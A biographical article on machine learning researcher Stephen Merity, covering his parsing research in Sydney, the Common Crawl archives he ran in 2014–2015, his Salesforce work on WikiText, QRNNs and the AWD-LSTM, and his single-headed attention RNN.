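# Stephen Merity (Smerity): career, research and public writing

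## Education in Sydney and at Harvard, and the Common Crawl archives

Stephen Merity, known online as Smerity, is a machine learning researcher who works on language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. He studied information technology at the University of Sydney, where he submitted an honours thesis in November 2011, and later took a master's degree in computational science and engineering at Harvard University. In 2014 and 2015 he ran the crawls at Common Crawl, a non-profit that publishes free copies of billions of web pages. He then joined the startup MetaMind, which became Salesforce Research, and his papers with colleagues there date from 2016 to 2018. He later began working on his own, and in *Welcome to State of the Smerity* he calls himself "an independent AI researcher".

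A language model assigns probabilities to the next token in a text, given the tokens before it. A token may be a word, a fragment of a word, a character or a byte. After "the cat sat on the", a good model gives "mat" a high probability and "of" almost none. Researchers score these models by perplexity. They run the model over text it wasn't trained on, note the probability it gave to each token that actually came next, and divide one by the geometric mean of those probabilities. If two successive tokens had probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4. Lower perplexity is better, and a model that always gave equal probability to 50 possible tokens would have a perplexity of 50. Two perplexities are comparable only if they come from the same text, split into the same tokens.

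Language models differ mainly in how they carry information forward from earlier text. A recurrent network reads a sequence step by step and keeps a running summary in a fixed-length list of numbers, so it tends to lose details from far back. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is a recurrent network with gates that control what it keeps and discards. Attention instead lets a model access earlier positions directly and weight them by relevance. Each separate lookup is called a "head". The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, has many attention heads and no recurrence. Most large language models came to use it.

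### Sydney: sentence roles and faster parsing

Merity's earliest research, which did not involve neural networks, was on labelling each sentence of a scientific article with its role in the argument. *Accurate Argumentative Zoning with Maximum Entropy models* (Merity, Murphy and Curran, 2009) describes a program trained to do this using the seven roles in a scheme by the computational linguist Simone Teufel: background, other people's work, the authors' own work, the paper's aim, remarks on how the text is organised, contrast with earlier work, and earlier work on which the paper builds. Summarising software could then use the labels to pick out only the aims, say, or only the contrasts.

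Their classifier used the words in each sentence, pairs of neighbouring words, the sentence's length and position, and the labels of the previous four sentences. On 80 computational linguistics papers, containing about 12,000 sentences, it reached an F-score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 96.88%. The team's rebuild of Teufel's older system scored 76.8% on the same papers. Nearly all of the gain came from the words and word pairs. Removing them lowered the score by more than 20 points, while removing any other type of clue lowered it by little more than one. On a second collection, of astronomy papers, the classifier scored 97.9%, and adding hand-marked names of galaxies and telescopes made almost no difference. These scores make the method look slightly better than it is, because most sentences in a paper describe the authors' own work, and a program that always guessed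 "own" would already get about 70%.

Merity's honours thesis was on parsing, the task of working out a sentence's grammatical structure. Parsing is difficult because sentences can be ambiguous. In "I saw John with binoculars", either the speaker or John has the binoculars, and each reading has its own structure. Longer sentences can have many more possible structures. *Integrated Tagging and Pruning via Shift-Reduce CCG Parsing* (Merity, 2011) gives the example of a 108-token sentence with more than 10²³ possible analyses.

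James Curran, who supervised the thesis, had helped build a fast parser called C&C. It needed the whole sentence before it could begin, which ruled out uses such as speech recognition, where the words arrive one at a time. Merity replaced its core with an algorithm that reads from left to right and stores every partial analysis so far in one compact structure. The new version worked but was slower than the original, so he pruned the partial analyses. After each word, a small classifier predicts which of them will end up in the parser's best-scoring analysis of the whole sentence, and the parser drops the rest. The classifier learns from the parser's own unpruned output. The best analysis used under 7% of what the parser had built, so in principle it could drop a great deal.

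*Frontier Pruning for Shift-Reduce CCG Parsing*, a workshop paper by Merity and Curran from the same year, reports a final test on 2,407 sentences. With hand-checked part-of-speech tags, pruning raised the parser's speed from 71.3 to 95.4 sentences a second, while the labelled F-score fell from 86.78 to 86.51. The original C&C parser ran at 96.3, so pruning only brought the new parser close to C&C's speed on this test. With automatic tags, which a working system would have to use, the speed rose from 61.2 to 84.9, slightly ahead of C&C's 82.0. This is the 39% speed gain given in the thesis abstract. The gain was limited partly because the pruning itself took time. Merity and Curran replaced some of the more informative clues with faster ones because the better clues took more time than they saved.

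Merity also fed the partial analyses back into the programs that tag each word, which improved sentence-level accuracy in part-of-speech tagging by 3.40%. In the slides for their workshop talk, Merity and Curran (2011) call parsing "too slow for web-scale text", a motive for the work that fits his next job well. Sydney awarded him first-class honours and the University Medal.

In *About Me*, Merity lists Google Sydney, Freelancer.com and Grok Learning among the places he worked, but gives no dates. Grok Learning teaches programming to high school students online, and Merity describes himself as its first employee in his profile on Hacker News, a programmers' forum. He also attended the National Computer Science School, a summer school at the University of Sydney, every year from 2007 to 2014, as a student for the first two years and then as a tutor. His talks indicate that he was in Sydney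 until March 2013. By April 2014 he was a master's candidate at Harvard, working on machine learning and the analysis of large datasets.

### Common Crawl and its three file types

Gil Elbaz founded Common Crawl in 2007, after several years at Google. According to Baack's report for Mozilla, *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (2024), Elbaz had seen there how much a company gains from having data that nobody else has. A crawler is a program that fetches web pages automatically. Anybody can write a small one, but crawling billions of pages takes a cluster of machines, a lot of storage and someone to deal with complaints from site owners. A university group that wants to study a billion pages would spend most of its effort getting them. Common Crawl collects the pages once, Amazon hosts them, and anyone can download them for free.

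The organisation has always been tiny, and Merity was its only engineer. The duties listed in an undated Common Crawl advertisement for a crawl engineer give an idea of the work: starting clusters of rented machines, running the open-source crawler Nutch on them, replacing machines that drop out partway through, obeying sites' robots.txt files, which state what a crawler may visit, publishing the data, answering users' questions, writing blog posts and giving talks. Merity spoke about web data in San Francisco, Berlin, Oslo and Tel Aviv between July 2014 and July 2015.

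His first known piece of writing for Common Crawl was a guest post published on 2 April 2014, while he was still at Harvard. *Navigating the WARC file format* (Merity, 2014) explained a change in how the organisation stored its data, which comes in three kinds of file.

- **WARC** (Web ARChive) files hold the raw crawl: the request that the crawler sent, the server's complete response, and notes on the crawl itself. The response includes the headers, lines of technical information that a browser normally hides. In Merity's sample, from an Orlando radio station's website, one header was a job advert aimed at any programmer nosy enough to read it.
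- **WAT** files hold metadata computed from the WARC files, such as the headers, the page title and the links on the page.
- **WET** files hold only the plain text, with the page's address and the text's length in front.

He supplied a sample program for each type of file. One counted HTML tags in the WARC files, another counted types of server software in the WAT files, and the third counted words in the WET files. Common Crawl's *April 2014 Crawl Data Available* (2014) lists the compressed sizes for that month's archive as 37.47 tebibytes of WARC files (a tebibyte is about 1.1 terabytes), 12.55 of WAT files and 4.57 of WET files. Someone who needs only the words can therefore download the WET files, which are about an eighth the size of the WARC files.

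Common Crawl's *Get Started*, the current guide for users, has samples of a single page, Wikipedia's article on Saturn. The WARC record begins with the time of the capture, the page's address and the numerical address of Wikipedia's server. Wikipedia's headers come next, including the page's language (English) and when it last changed, followed by the HTML code. The whole record is about 636,000 bytes. A WAT record reduces such a page to structured fields for the headers, title and links, without the article itself. The WET record has the text without the code, and is about 80,000 bytes. It comes from a capture 14 months older than the WARC sample, so the two sizes are only roughly comparable. The text begins with the page's title, "Saturn - Wikipedia", followed by the lines "Jump to content" and "Main menu", because the conversion removes the code but keeps the words of the menus along with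 those of the article.

The files from Merity's time have known defects. The crawler cut off pages at one mebibyte (about a million bytes), a limit that Common Crawl raised to five mebibytes in March 2025. Until late 2016, a bug in the conversion software also corrupted the WET text of pages that did not use UTF-8, now the standard character encoding. The WARC files are therefore a better starting point for work with non-English text from 2014 or 2015.

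### Fifteen archives

Common Crawl's blog index lists 15 archives under Merity's name. The sizes come from the announcements, many of which qualify them with "over" or "approximately".

| Archive | Announced | Pages (billions) | Terabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2014 | 16 July 2014 | 2.6 | 183 |
| July 2014 | 7 August 2014 | 3.6 | 266 |
| August 2014 | 22 September 2014 | 2.8 | 200 |
| September 2014 | 12 November 2014 | 2.98 | 220 |
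| October 2014 | 20 November 2014 | 3.72 | 254 |
| November 2014 | 24 December 2014 | 1.95 | 135 |
| December 2014 | 9 January 2015 | 2.08 | 160 |
| January 2015 | 4 March 2015 | 1.82 | 139 |
| February 2015 | 31 March 2015 | 1.9 | 145 |
| March 2015 | 20 May 2015 | 1.64 | 124 |
| April 2015 | 28 May 2015 | 2.11 | 168 |
| May 2015 | 8 July 2015 | 2.05 | 159 |
| June 2015 | 23 July 2015 | 1.67 | 131 |
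| July 2015 | 15 August 2015 | 1.81 | 145 |
| August 2015 | 10 October 2015 | 1.84 | 149 |
| **Total** | | **34.57** | **2,578** |

The list looks complete. It has an archive for every month from July 2014, and Common Crawl published none for May or June of that year. Common Crawl announced the archive before the first entry under its own name, in *March 2014 Crawl Data Now Available* (2014), a week before Merity's guest post introduced him as a Harvard student. The list's total also agrees with his own accounts. Smerity gives 35 billion web pages and over 2.5 petabytes (a petabyte is a thousand terabytes), and the Hacker News profile gives "over 34 billion URLs". Adding the March archive would bring the count to over 37 billion, so he evidently leaves it out too.

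The terabytes measure the data before compression. The 34.6 billion figure counts captures, so a page that the crawler fetched in two different months counts twice. Sebastian Nagel, who later took over the crawls, reported in *June 2017 crawl archive now available* (2017) that about 33% of the addresses in that crawl also appeared in the one before. For more recent crawls, Baack reports that about half the addresses had appeared in an earlier crawl. Common Crawl chose its addresses differently by then, so these figures do not give a rate for 2014 and 2015. Still, the number of distinct pages in Merity's archives is probably well under 34 billion.

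Between 2013 and 2016 Common Crawl depended largely on lists of web addresses donated by other organisations, above all the search engine startup blekko, which it thanked by name in its April 2014 announcement. Merity's job was to turn these lists into archives and make the archives usable. Alongside his second archive, Common Crawl released gzipstream, a Python library for reading the files (*July 2014 Crawl Data Available*, 2014).

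No source gives the day he left. He announced the August 2015 archive on 10 October 2015, and an interim engineer announced the September one on 16 November, so the handover happened in or near those five weeks. Nagel did not start until April 2016, as Common Crawl announced in *Welcome, Sebastian!* (2016). That spring, someone signing as Sara wrote to the mailing list that the organisation had been without an engineer "for some time" and thanked Merity and three others for helping to fill the gap. He may well have helped after he formally left. Common Crawl's team page, under *Stephen Merity*, lists him as an emeritus member.

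### How language model developers came to use the data

Researchers in language processing were using Common Crawl before Merity left. One of the earliest examples Baack found is a 2014 paper by Jeffrey Pennington, Richard Socher and Christopher Manning on representing words as lists of numbers. Socher also founded MetaMind, Merity's next employer. Demand grew after the transformer arrived because developers could now use far more text. Common Crawl made up more than 80% of the tokens in the training data of GPT-3, which OpenAI published in 2020 and later developed into ChatGPT. Baack found that at least 30 of 47 text-generating models from 2019 to October 2023 were trained on some filtered version of Common Crawl. The real number may be higher, since the developers of several prominent models disclosed nothing about their data.

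Merity's crawls stop in 2015, and Baack reports that developers usually combine archives from 2017 onward, so these models were probably not trained on his crawls. His connection to them is indirect. He kept the service running by himself for more than a year, and developers still take their text from WARC and WET files, which he explained in his guest post.

Baack mainly criticizes Common Crawl for filtering so little. The archives contain hate speech, pornography and a lot of leftover menu text, like the lines near the top of the Saturn record. Developers therefore clean the data before training, mostly by using a version someone else has cleaned, such as C4 from Google's parent company, Alphabet. Baack considers the popular versions crude because they remove pornography and menus but leave in plenty of other harmful material.

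Common Crawl leaves such material in deliberately. Its director told Baack that a researcher measuring how common hate speech is in a country needs it in the data, and that sorting the content is up to users. In 2011 the organisation made the same argument about spam, because building a spam filter requires examples of spam. It now tries to avoid spam, partly because the crawler can get stuck in networks of junk pages. Leaving material in is a sound policy for research, and a crawl filtered for chatbots would be less useful to everyone else. But the policy doesn't protect people who use a chatbot whose developer filtered the data carelessly. Baack mostly looks to developers to solve that problem, but also wants Common Crawl to be more open about the gaps in its data. The archives favour English and sites that many others link to, and they are a small sample of the web, although people sometimes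 describe models as trained on "the entire internet".

Common Crawl still releases an archive every month. According to its blog, the October 2026 archive has 2.16 billion pages and 371 tebibytes of data. It has far fewer pages than Merity's October 2014 archive but much more data, nearly three times as much per page. Some of that difference must come from the higher limit on page size. In October 2025 Common Crawl began supplying IBM's quality and topic ratings with the pages, so users can filter by rating without Common Crawl having to delete anything.

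Publishers, for their part, object to their work being in the archives at all. *The New York Times* had its articles removed and blocks the crawler. In late 2025 *The Atlantic* accused Common Crawl of lying to publishers about its activities, and Common Crawl replied that the article contained "false and misleading claims". Earlier that year Common Crawl had begun publishing a register of every legal request to opt out. Skrenta (2026), writing as executive director, said in *Q2 2026 Update* that the organisation was still refining the register. He added that it was taking part in work at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, on a common way for publishers to state how others may use their content.

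## Research at MetaMind and Salesforce with Socher, Bradbury and Keskar

MetaMind was a startup in Palo Alto, California, that sold businesses software for deep learning, which is machine learning with many-layered neural networks. MetaMind (2014) announced its launch on 5 December 2014, with ten employees and $8 million from the investment firm Khosla Ventures and Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce. Its products included a program that named the food in a photograph and a web page where customers could train their own classifiers by dragging in examples. Richard Socher co-founded the company and was its chief technology officer. Sven Strohband of Khosla Ventures was chief executive, and McNulty (2014), in *Deep Learning Specialists Metamind Pick Up $8M Backing to Make AI Tech*, also names him as a co-founder. According to *New Startup Sets Out to Bring Google-Style AI to the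 Masses* (2014), Socher had turned down attractive offers from big internet companies because he wanted to build deep learning tools anyone could use.

Merity probably joined MetaMind between October 2015, when he announced his last Common Crawl archive, and March 2016, when a research paper listed him there, though no source gives the exact date. Salesforce, which makes software for managing customer relations, announced on 4 April 2016 that it had bought MetaMind. Kokalitcheva (2016), in *Salesforce Acquires A.I. Startup MetaMind*, reported that the terms were secret and that MetaMind's own service would close by June. Socher became chief scientist at Salesforce. Merity was a senior research scientist at Salesforce Research, according to his Hacker News profile.

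Socher co-wrote every paper Merity lists from these years. Merity marks himself as joint first author with Caiming Xiong on dynamic memory networks, with James Bradbury on quasi-recurrent networks, and with Nitish Shirish Keskar on the AWD-LSTM and its two follow-ups in 2018. He was sole first author of the pointer sentinel paper, written with Xiong, Bradbury and Socher, and of a 2017 paper with Bryan McCann and Socher on keeping recurrent networks from overfitting.

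### Dynamic memory networks

Kumar, Ondruska and colleagues, including Bradbury and Socher, introduced the dynamic memory network at MetaMind in *Ask Me Anything* (2015). The network answers questions about a story by going through it several times and changing what it searches for after each pass. Suppose a story contains the sentence "Mary picked up the football" and, some lines later, "Mary went to the garden". A program that only searches for sentences resembling the question "Where is the football?" will miss the answer, because the second sentence doesn't mention a football. Xiong, Merity and Socher improved the design in *Dynamic Memory Networks for Visual and Textual Question Answering* (2016).

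The network turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which the paper calls a fact, and turns the question into another such list. The question also serves as the first memory. On each pass the network compares every fact with the question and the current memory, and gives each fact a weight between 0 and 1. The weights add up to 1. A small recurrent network then reads the facts in order and updates its summary:

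hᵢ = gᵢ · uᵢ + (1 − gᵢ) · hᵢ₋₁

Here hᵢ₋₁ is the summary before fact i, uᵢ is a proposed new summary that includes the fact, and gᵢ is the fact's weight. A weight near 0 leaves the summary almost unchanged. At the end of the pass, the network combines the summary with the question and the old memory to make a new memory. In the football story, the first pass can pick out the sentence about Mary picking up the ball, which adds her to the memory, and the second pass can then find that she is in the garden.

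The 2015 version did well when its training data marked which sentences mattered for each answer, but the 2016 version had to learn this from the answers alone. Xiong and colleagues tested it on bAbI, which has 20 types of artificial question with 10,000 training examples each. Without the marks, the 2015 version got 11.8% of answers wrong on average, and the 2016 version got 2.8% wrong. On questions that needed two facts, the error fell from 36.0% to 0.3%. Most of the improvement came from a layer that passes information forwards and backwards between sentences before the first pass. Results on some question types varied from run to run, so the team trained the model ten times and kept the run with the best validation score.

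It still got 45.3% of basic induction questions wrong. An earlier network with a simpler memory update got only 0.4% wrong, and Xiong and colleagues suspect that their more complex update was the reason their network did worse.

The same network could also answer questions about photographs. The team divided each picture into a 14-by-14 grid and treated the 196 squares as sentences. On a large public test, the network scored 60.4%, compared with 58.9% for the best earlier system. It was weak at counting, possibly because objects often cross the borders between squares.

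### The pointer sentinel model and WikiText

Language models have a similar memory problem. An article may introduce a person whose name is the obvious next word two paragraphs later. An LSTM may have lost the name by then, especially if it is rare. *Pointer Sentinel Mixture Models* (Merity, Xiong and colleagues, 2016) gave the LSTM a second way to predict a word, by copying it from the recent text.

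The LSTM gives every word in a fixed vocabulary a probability, as usual. The pointer compares the network's current state with its states at the previous 100 words and divides its attention among those positions. If a word occurs several times, its shares add up. The model then mixes the two sets of probabilities:

p(w) = g · p_vocab(w) + (1 − g) · p_pointer(w)

The gate g is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose g is 0.7 and the next word is a rare name, with a probability of 0.0001 from the vocabulary and 0.4 from the pointer. The mixture gives it 0.7 × 0.0001 + 0.3 × 0.4, or about 0.12, which is 1,200 times what the vocabulary alone would give. The pointer can't help with a word that isn't among the last 100, but such a word loses only 30% of its vocabulary probability.

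The model computes g separately for each word. It divides its attention between the 100 positions in the window and an extra entry called the sentinel, and g is the sentinel's share. In this example, the sentinel gets 70% of the attention, the earlier occurrences of the name get 12%, and the other words in the window get 18%. The name therefore gets 12/30, or 0.4, of the pointer's probability.

An earlier pointer model relied on the network's summary to decide when to copy. With a window of 100 words, that summary would have to track every word in the window and when each was about to drop out. In one of the paper's examples, the pointer went back 97 words to "gen. douglas" to complete "gen." The right answer was "noriega", but Merity and colleagues think a person with the same context would have guessed Douglas too.

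On the Penn Treebank, then the standard test for language models, the pointer sentinel model had a perplexity of 70.9, slightly better than the previous record of 71.3, with a third fewer parameters (the numbers a network learns in training). The same network without a pointer scored 80.6, which better shows how much the pointer helped. The gains were largest on rare words.

The Penn Treebank was a poor test of this ability. Its text comes from *The Wall Street Journal*, but the version that language modellers used was in lower case, had almost no punctuation, and replaced every number with the letter N. It kept only the 10,000 most frequent words and replaced the rest with a marker for "unknown". Other, larger datasets had restrictive licences or shuffled their sentences, which leaves little for a model to carry over from one sentence to the next.

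For this reason the same paper introduced WikiText, which consists of whole Wikipedia articles that the site's editors had rated "Good" or "Featured". It keeps capitals, punctuation and numbers, and uses the same file format as the Penn Treebank so that existing programs could read it.

| | Penn Treebank | WikiText-2 | WikiText-103 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 929,590 | 2,088,628 | 103,227,021 |
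| Vocabulary | 10,000 | 33,278 | 267,735 |
| Share of "unknown" markers | 4.8% | 2.6% | 0.4% |

The two WikiText sets have the same 60 test articles but different vocabularies, so their perplexities are not comparable. On WikiText-2 the pointer lowered perplexity from 100.9 to 80.8, about twice the drop in points on the Penn Treebank.

### Quasi-recurrent networks

The pointer made the LSTM more accurate but no faster. At every step an LSTM multiplies its previous output by a large matrix, so it can't start on word 100 until it has finished word 99. Graphics cards are fast because they do thousands of calculations at once, so working through the words one at a time leaves much of the card idle. In *Quasi-Recurrent Neural Networks*, Bradbury, Merity and colleagues (2016) removed the matrix multiplications from the part of the calculation that has to run in sequence.

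A quasi-recurrent network, or QRNN, works in two stages. The first is a convolution, which applies the same calculation to every short stretch of text, usually a word and the one before it. For each position it produces candidate values (z) and the settings of the gates. No position depends on the result at another, so the card can do the whole text in parallel. The second stage, pooling, runs through the text in order:

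cₜ = fₜ · cₜ₋₁ + (1 − fₜ) · zₜ

The new state c is an average of the old state and the candidate, weighted by the forget gate f. For example, if a number in the old state is 0.8, with a candidate of 0.2 and a gate of 0.9, its new value is 0.74. Pooling is still sequential, but it needs only simple arithmetic on each number and takes very little time.

Bradbury and colleagues trained a QRNN and an LSTM to tell positive from negative film reviews. The QRNN took 150 seconds for each pass through the data, and the LSTM, running on NVIDIA's optimised software, took 480. The QRNN was also slightly more accurate, at 91.4% against 90.9%. When trained to translate German to English character by character, the QRNN took 1.0 hours per pass, against 4.2 for the LSTM, and translated better.

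The abstract's figure of "up to 16 times faster" is for a single layer run on its own with a batch of eight long sequences. With 256 sequences in a batch, the speedup fell to 1.3 or 1.4 times, because a large batch keeps the GPU busy even with an LSTM. Outside users could gain much less. *Disentangling Human Dynamics for Pedestrian Locomotion Forecasting with Noisy Supervision* (2019), which used a QRNN to predict how pedestrians will move, reports 825 milliseconds per batch against 886 for an LSTM, a saving of 7%.

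### The AWD-LSTM

By 2017 researchers had proposed many elaborate replacements for the LSTM. The best published score on the Penn Treebank, 62.4, came from a design found by automated search. Merity, Keskar and Socher (2017), in *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models*, kept an ordinary three-layer LSTM, changed how they trained it, and reached 57.3. They called the result the AWD-LSTM, after its two main techniques, averaging and weight-dropping.

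Weight-dropping guards against overfitting. A network with 24 million parameters can memorise much of a training text of under a million words and then do badly on new text. The usual remedy, dropout, sets random parts of the network to zero during training so that it can't depend too heavily on any of them. But in a recurrent network, zeroing different parts of its summary of the text so far at every word damages the network's memory. For each batch, the AWD-LSTM instead zeroes a random half of the recurrent weights, which carry information from one word to the next, and keeps them at zero throughout. NVIDIA's fast LSTM software needs no changes, because it just receives a different set of weights.

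Ordinary training adjusts the weights a little after each batch, and because every batch is different, towards the end the weights jitter around a good solution without settling on it. Averaging the weights over many steps smooths out the jitter, but starting too early includes poor weights from the beginning of training, and starting too late wastes time. The AWD-LSTM chooses the starting point automatically. The program measures perplexity on validation text after each pass through the data and begins averaging when the score has failed to improve over several checks. It waits for several because one bad check could be chance, and it can't undo the switch.

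Merity and colleagues then removed the techniques one at a time. Removing weight-dropping caused the largest increase in Penn Treebank perplexity, from 57.3 to 68.9. Replacing averaging with ordinary training raised it to 63.7. Removing the penalties from the paper with McCann, which discourage large outputs and sudden changes between one step and the next, raised it by three points.

On WikiText-2 the model scored 65.8, almost the same as the 65.9 that Melis, Dyer and Blunsom reached around the same time by carefully tuning a slightly modified LSTM. Their result supports Merity's more than a wider lead would have, because two groups had independently found that a well-trained LSTM could beat newer designs. This suggests that some of those designs had looked good because researchers compared them with badly tuned LSTMs.

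Adding a cache, a relative of the pointer that needs no training of its own, lowered the scores to 52.8 on the Penn Treebank and 52.0 on WikiText-2. Merity and colleagues concluded that LSTMs still failed to remember recent words well. They were probably right, because the cache helped a lot with names such as Churchill and Blythe. But its largest total gain on WikiText-2 came from the "unknown" marker, nearly five times the gain from any real word, so part of the improvement came from predicting an artefact of the dataset.

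Salesforce's *A Domain Specific Language for Automated RNN Architecture Search* describes a system for finding new network designs that Merity built in the same year with Martin Schrimpf, Bradbury and Socher. The system writes candidate recurrent networks in a small formal language, predicts which ones look promising, trains those, and uses the results to improve its predictions. Many of the designs it found went against the researchers' intuitions. In public, though, Merity was arguing for simpler models. The title of a talk he gave that October includes the words "why complex isn't necessarily better in deep learning".

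### WikiText-103 in 12 hours

The AWD-LSTM's records were on small datasets. WikiText-103 has about 50 times as much training text as WikiText-2, and its vocabulary has 267,735 words, so calculating a probability for each one at every step is slow. In *Scalable Language Modeling* (2018), Merity, Keskar and colleagues replaced the LSTM with a QRNN and sorted the vocabulary by frequency. They put common words on a short list and grouped rare ones into clusters, each with a single representative on the list. For most words, the model then had to calculate probabilities only for the short list.

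It reached a perplexity of 33.0 after 12 hours on one graphics card. The best earlier system reached 37.2 with four cards and 44.9 with one. Each batch took 233 milliseconds, compared with 726 for an LSTM.

A month later, *An Analysis of Neural Language Modeling at Multiple Scales* (Merity, Keskar and Socher, 2018) gave a fuller account that also covered models that predict single characters, where the QRNN did worse. The main test was enwik8, the first 100 million bytes of a copy of Wikipedia. Scores are in bits per character, the average number of bits a model needs to encode each character, so lower is better. The LSTM scored 1.232, while a smaller QRNN scored 1.336, which was also worse than other models of its size. The paper attributes this to the QRNN updating each number in its state independently during pooling, whereas an LSTM mixes them all at every step and can adapt faster within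 a word.

The team also trained 200 models with random settings on WikiText-2. The amount of dropout mattered far more than the number or size of the layers, so someone with little computing time can make a reasonable guess at the sizes and use that time to tune dropout. They advised against using the Penn Treebank for character models, although they had just set the record on it, because its vocabulary of only 10,000 words makes the ends of words too easy to guess.

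### What overtook these models and what lasted

Transformers soon passed these scores. Merity's *Single Headed Attention RNN* (2019) lists enwik8 results of 1.232 for the AWD-LSTM, 1.11 for a 12-layer transformer, and 0.99 for a larger one. The 12-layer transformer beat the AWD-LSTM despite having slightly fewer parameters. The paper presents an upgraded AWD-LSTM with attention, which Merity built after leaving Salesforce.

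The AWD-LSTM was influential mainly through ULMFiT, a transfer learning method from the teaching and research group fast.ai. In transfer learning, developers train a model on a large body of general text, then adapt it to a particular job, such as sorting reviews, for which they have far fewer examples. Smerity describes the AWD-LSTM as the basis of ULMFiT, with the QRNN as an optional faster replacement. He also says the QRNN was used in production for handwriting recognition in Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, and in Deep Voice 2, a speech synthesis system from the Chinese company Baidu. According to the patent database Trea, Salesforce was granted patents for the pointer sentinel model in 2023 and for a QRNN design in January 2025.

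WikiText remained in use longer than the models its makers tested on it. By Merity's count, hundreds of papers have used it as a benchmark. Its main weakness is its closed vocabulary. It replaces any word that occurred fewer than three times with an "unknown" marker, so a model trained on it can never produce that word. Later language models avoid this by splitting rare words into fragments, which they can combine into words that were not in their training data.

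In 2019 Merity called himself the "foolish creator" of the dataset, but noted that a closed vocabulary had been reasonable when only translation systems used word fragments. He also pointed out that a large vocabulary wastes parameters on words a model rarely needs and makes overfitting easier. For his own experiments he converted WikiText-103 from a vocabulary of 267,735 words to one of 8,000 word fragments. He also proposed a successor, Evergreen WikiText, and asked other researchers and companies to help with it.

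## Independent research and the single-headed attention model

No source gives the date Merity left Salesforce, but it was between March 2018, when his last paper with Keskar and Socher came out, and November 2019, when he published one as an independent researcher. He had probably left by the summer of 2019, because he did the work for the new paper on a desktop computer in his San Francisco studio apartment. In his online journal, Smerity (2020) writes that he "left a lucrative job", presumably this one, and took time to work out what he wanted to do, rather than looking for a similar job or raising large sums of money. By November 2020 he considered this journey "a few years in the making", which fits a departure in 2018 slightly better than one in 2019.

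Merity is the only author of the 2019 paper, which gives his affiliation as "d/dx Times Labs". The symbol d/dx means taking a derivative in calculus, which is how neural networks work out how to adjust their weights. He shortens the name to "d/dx Labs" when he asks for help with Evergreen WikiText, and elsewhere he jokes about muttering to the "d/dx gods". No source mentions any staff, investors or products. When the podcaster Sam Charrington interviewed him in December 2019, the episode's web page described him as a "startup founder and independent researcher" but didn't name a company. Another listing for the episode calls him only "an independent researcher". The startup may have been d/dx Times Labs or a business he never announced.

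### How the SHA-RNN works

The paper describes the single-headed attention RNN, or SHA-RNN. Merity wanted to know what researchers might have built if nobody had published the transformer. He started from the AWD-LSTM, his well-trained but otherwise ordinary LSTM from Salesforce, and added a single attention head and a layer adapted from transformers.

The model reads text one byte at a time, which in English usually means one character. It turns each byte into a list of 1,024 numbers, passes the list through four layers, and outputs a probability for every possible next byte. Each layer begins with an LSTM, which summarizes the text so far in only 1,024 numbers. An LSTM working alone has to fit everything into that summary, from the last few letters to the subject of the article.

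The attention head relieves the LSTM of some of this work. It keeps the lists from up to 5,000 earlier positions, or roughly 800 words of English. The current list supplies a query, q, and each stored list supplies a key, kᵢ, and a value, vᵢ. The head multiplies the query and each key number by number and adds up the products, which gives a high score to positions that match. It then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

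aᵢ = exp(q · kᵢ / 32) / Σⱼ exp(q · kⱼ / 32)

Dividing by 32, the square root of 1,024, keeps the scores from growing too large. If there were only two stored positions, with scores of 2 and 0 after this division, their weights would be 0.88 and 0.12. The head averages the values using these weights and passes the result to the rest of the network. It can retrieve any information the LSTM stored, whereas the pointer in Merity's 2016 model could only copy a word from the recent text.

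In a transformer, queries, keys and values are each normally made by multiplying a list of numbers by a large matrix. With a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix, that takes about a million multiplications per list. Merity kept the matrix only for the query. For keys and values, the model multiplies each of the 1,024 stored numbers by a separate learned number. Making keys for all 5,000 positions therefore takes about 5 million multiplications instead of 5 billion. The model also never rewrites a stored list, so a longer memory adds little computation. Using one head instead of dozens saved so much space that Merity's graphics card stopped running out of memory.

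Each layer ends with what Merity calls the "Boom" layer. A matrix widens the list from 1,024 numbers to 4,096, which gives the network more room to combine information. A transformer would then narrow the list with a second matrix. The Boom layer instead cuts the 4,096 numbers into four blocks of 1,024 and adds the blocks together, so the first number of the result is the sum of the 1st, 1,025th, 2,049th and 3,073rd. This saves about 4 million parameters in every layer.

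### Results on enwik8

Merity tested the model on enwik8, a benchmark that his Salesforce team had also used and on which lower scores are better. It consists of 100 million bytes of Wikipedia. He trained on the first 90 million and kept 5 million each for validation and testing. He ran nearly all the work on one Titan V, a graphics card that NVIDIA had given him.

| Model | Attention heads | Parameters (millions) | Bits per character |
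|---|---|---|---|
| SHA-RNN, no attention | 0 | 51 | 1.330 |
| AWD-LSTM | 0 | 47 | 1.232 |
| Mogrifier LSTM | 0 | 48 | 1.146 |
| SHA-RNN, one head | 1 | 52 | 1.076 |
| SHA-RNN, a head in every layer | 4 | 54 | 1.068 |
| 64-layer transformer | 128 | 235 | 1.06 |
| Transformer-XL, 12 layers | 160 | 41 | 1.06 |
| Adaptive Transformer | 96 | 39 | 1.02 |
| Sparse Transformer | 240 | 95 | 0.99 |

Four attention heads improved the score by 0.262 bits and one head by 0.254, about 97% as much. Merity ran the one-head version the night before he submitted the paper, after noticing that "single headed" could mean either one head per layer or one head in all. It also trained much faster, taking 1,800 seconds per pass through the data compared with 4,020 for four heads, partly because its lower memory use allowed larger batches. Over 25 passes, training takes about 12.5 hours with one head and 28 with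 four.

The version without attention is a weak baseline. Merity gave it the settings he had chosen for the four-head model, without further tuning, and it did worse than his older AWD-LSTM. Against stronger baselines, the first head still accounts for nearly all of the four-head model's improvement. Its share is 95% when measured from the AWD-LSTM's 1.232 and 90% when measured from the Mogrifier LSTM, a modified LSTM from 2019. But the first head's gain shrinks from 0.254 bits to 0.156 against the AWD-LSTM and 0.070 against the Mogrifier LSTM. The results therefore support Merity's claim that extra heads added little to this model, but they overstate how much attention adds to a good LSTM.

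Transformer-XL and the Adaptive Transformer both scored better than the SHA-RNN with fewer parameters. Merity praised the Adaptive Transformer for training to strong results on a single graphics card in a matter of hours, so a researcher with one card didn't have to give up transformers. He presented the SHA-RNN as evidence that the field had dropped LSTMs too early, and said he would be happy for it to fail. He thought many attention heads were probably better for tasks where order matters less than it does in text.

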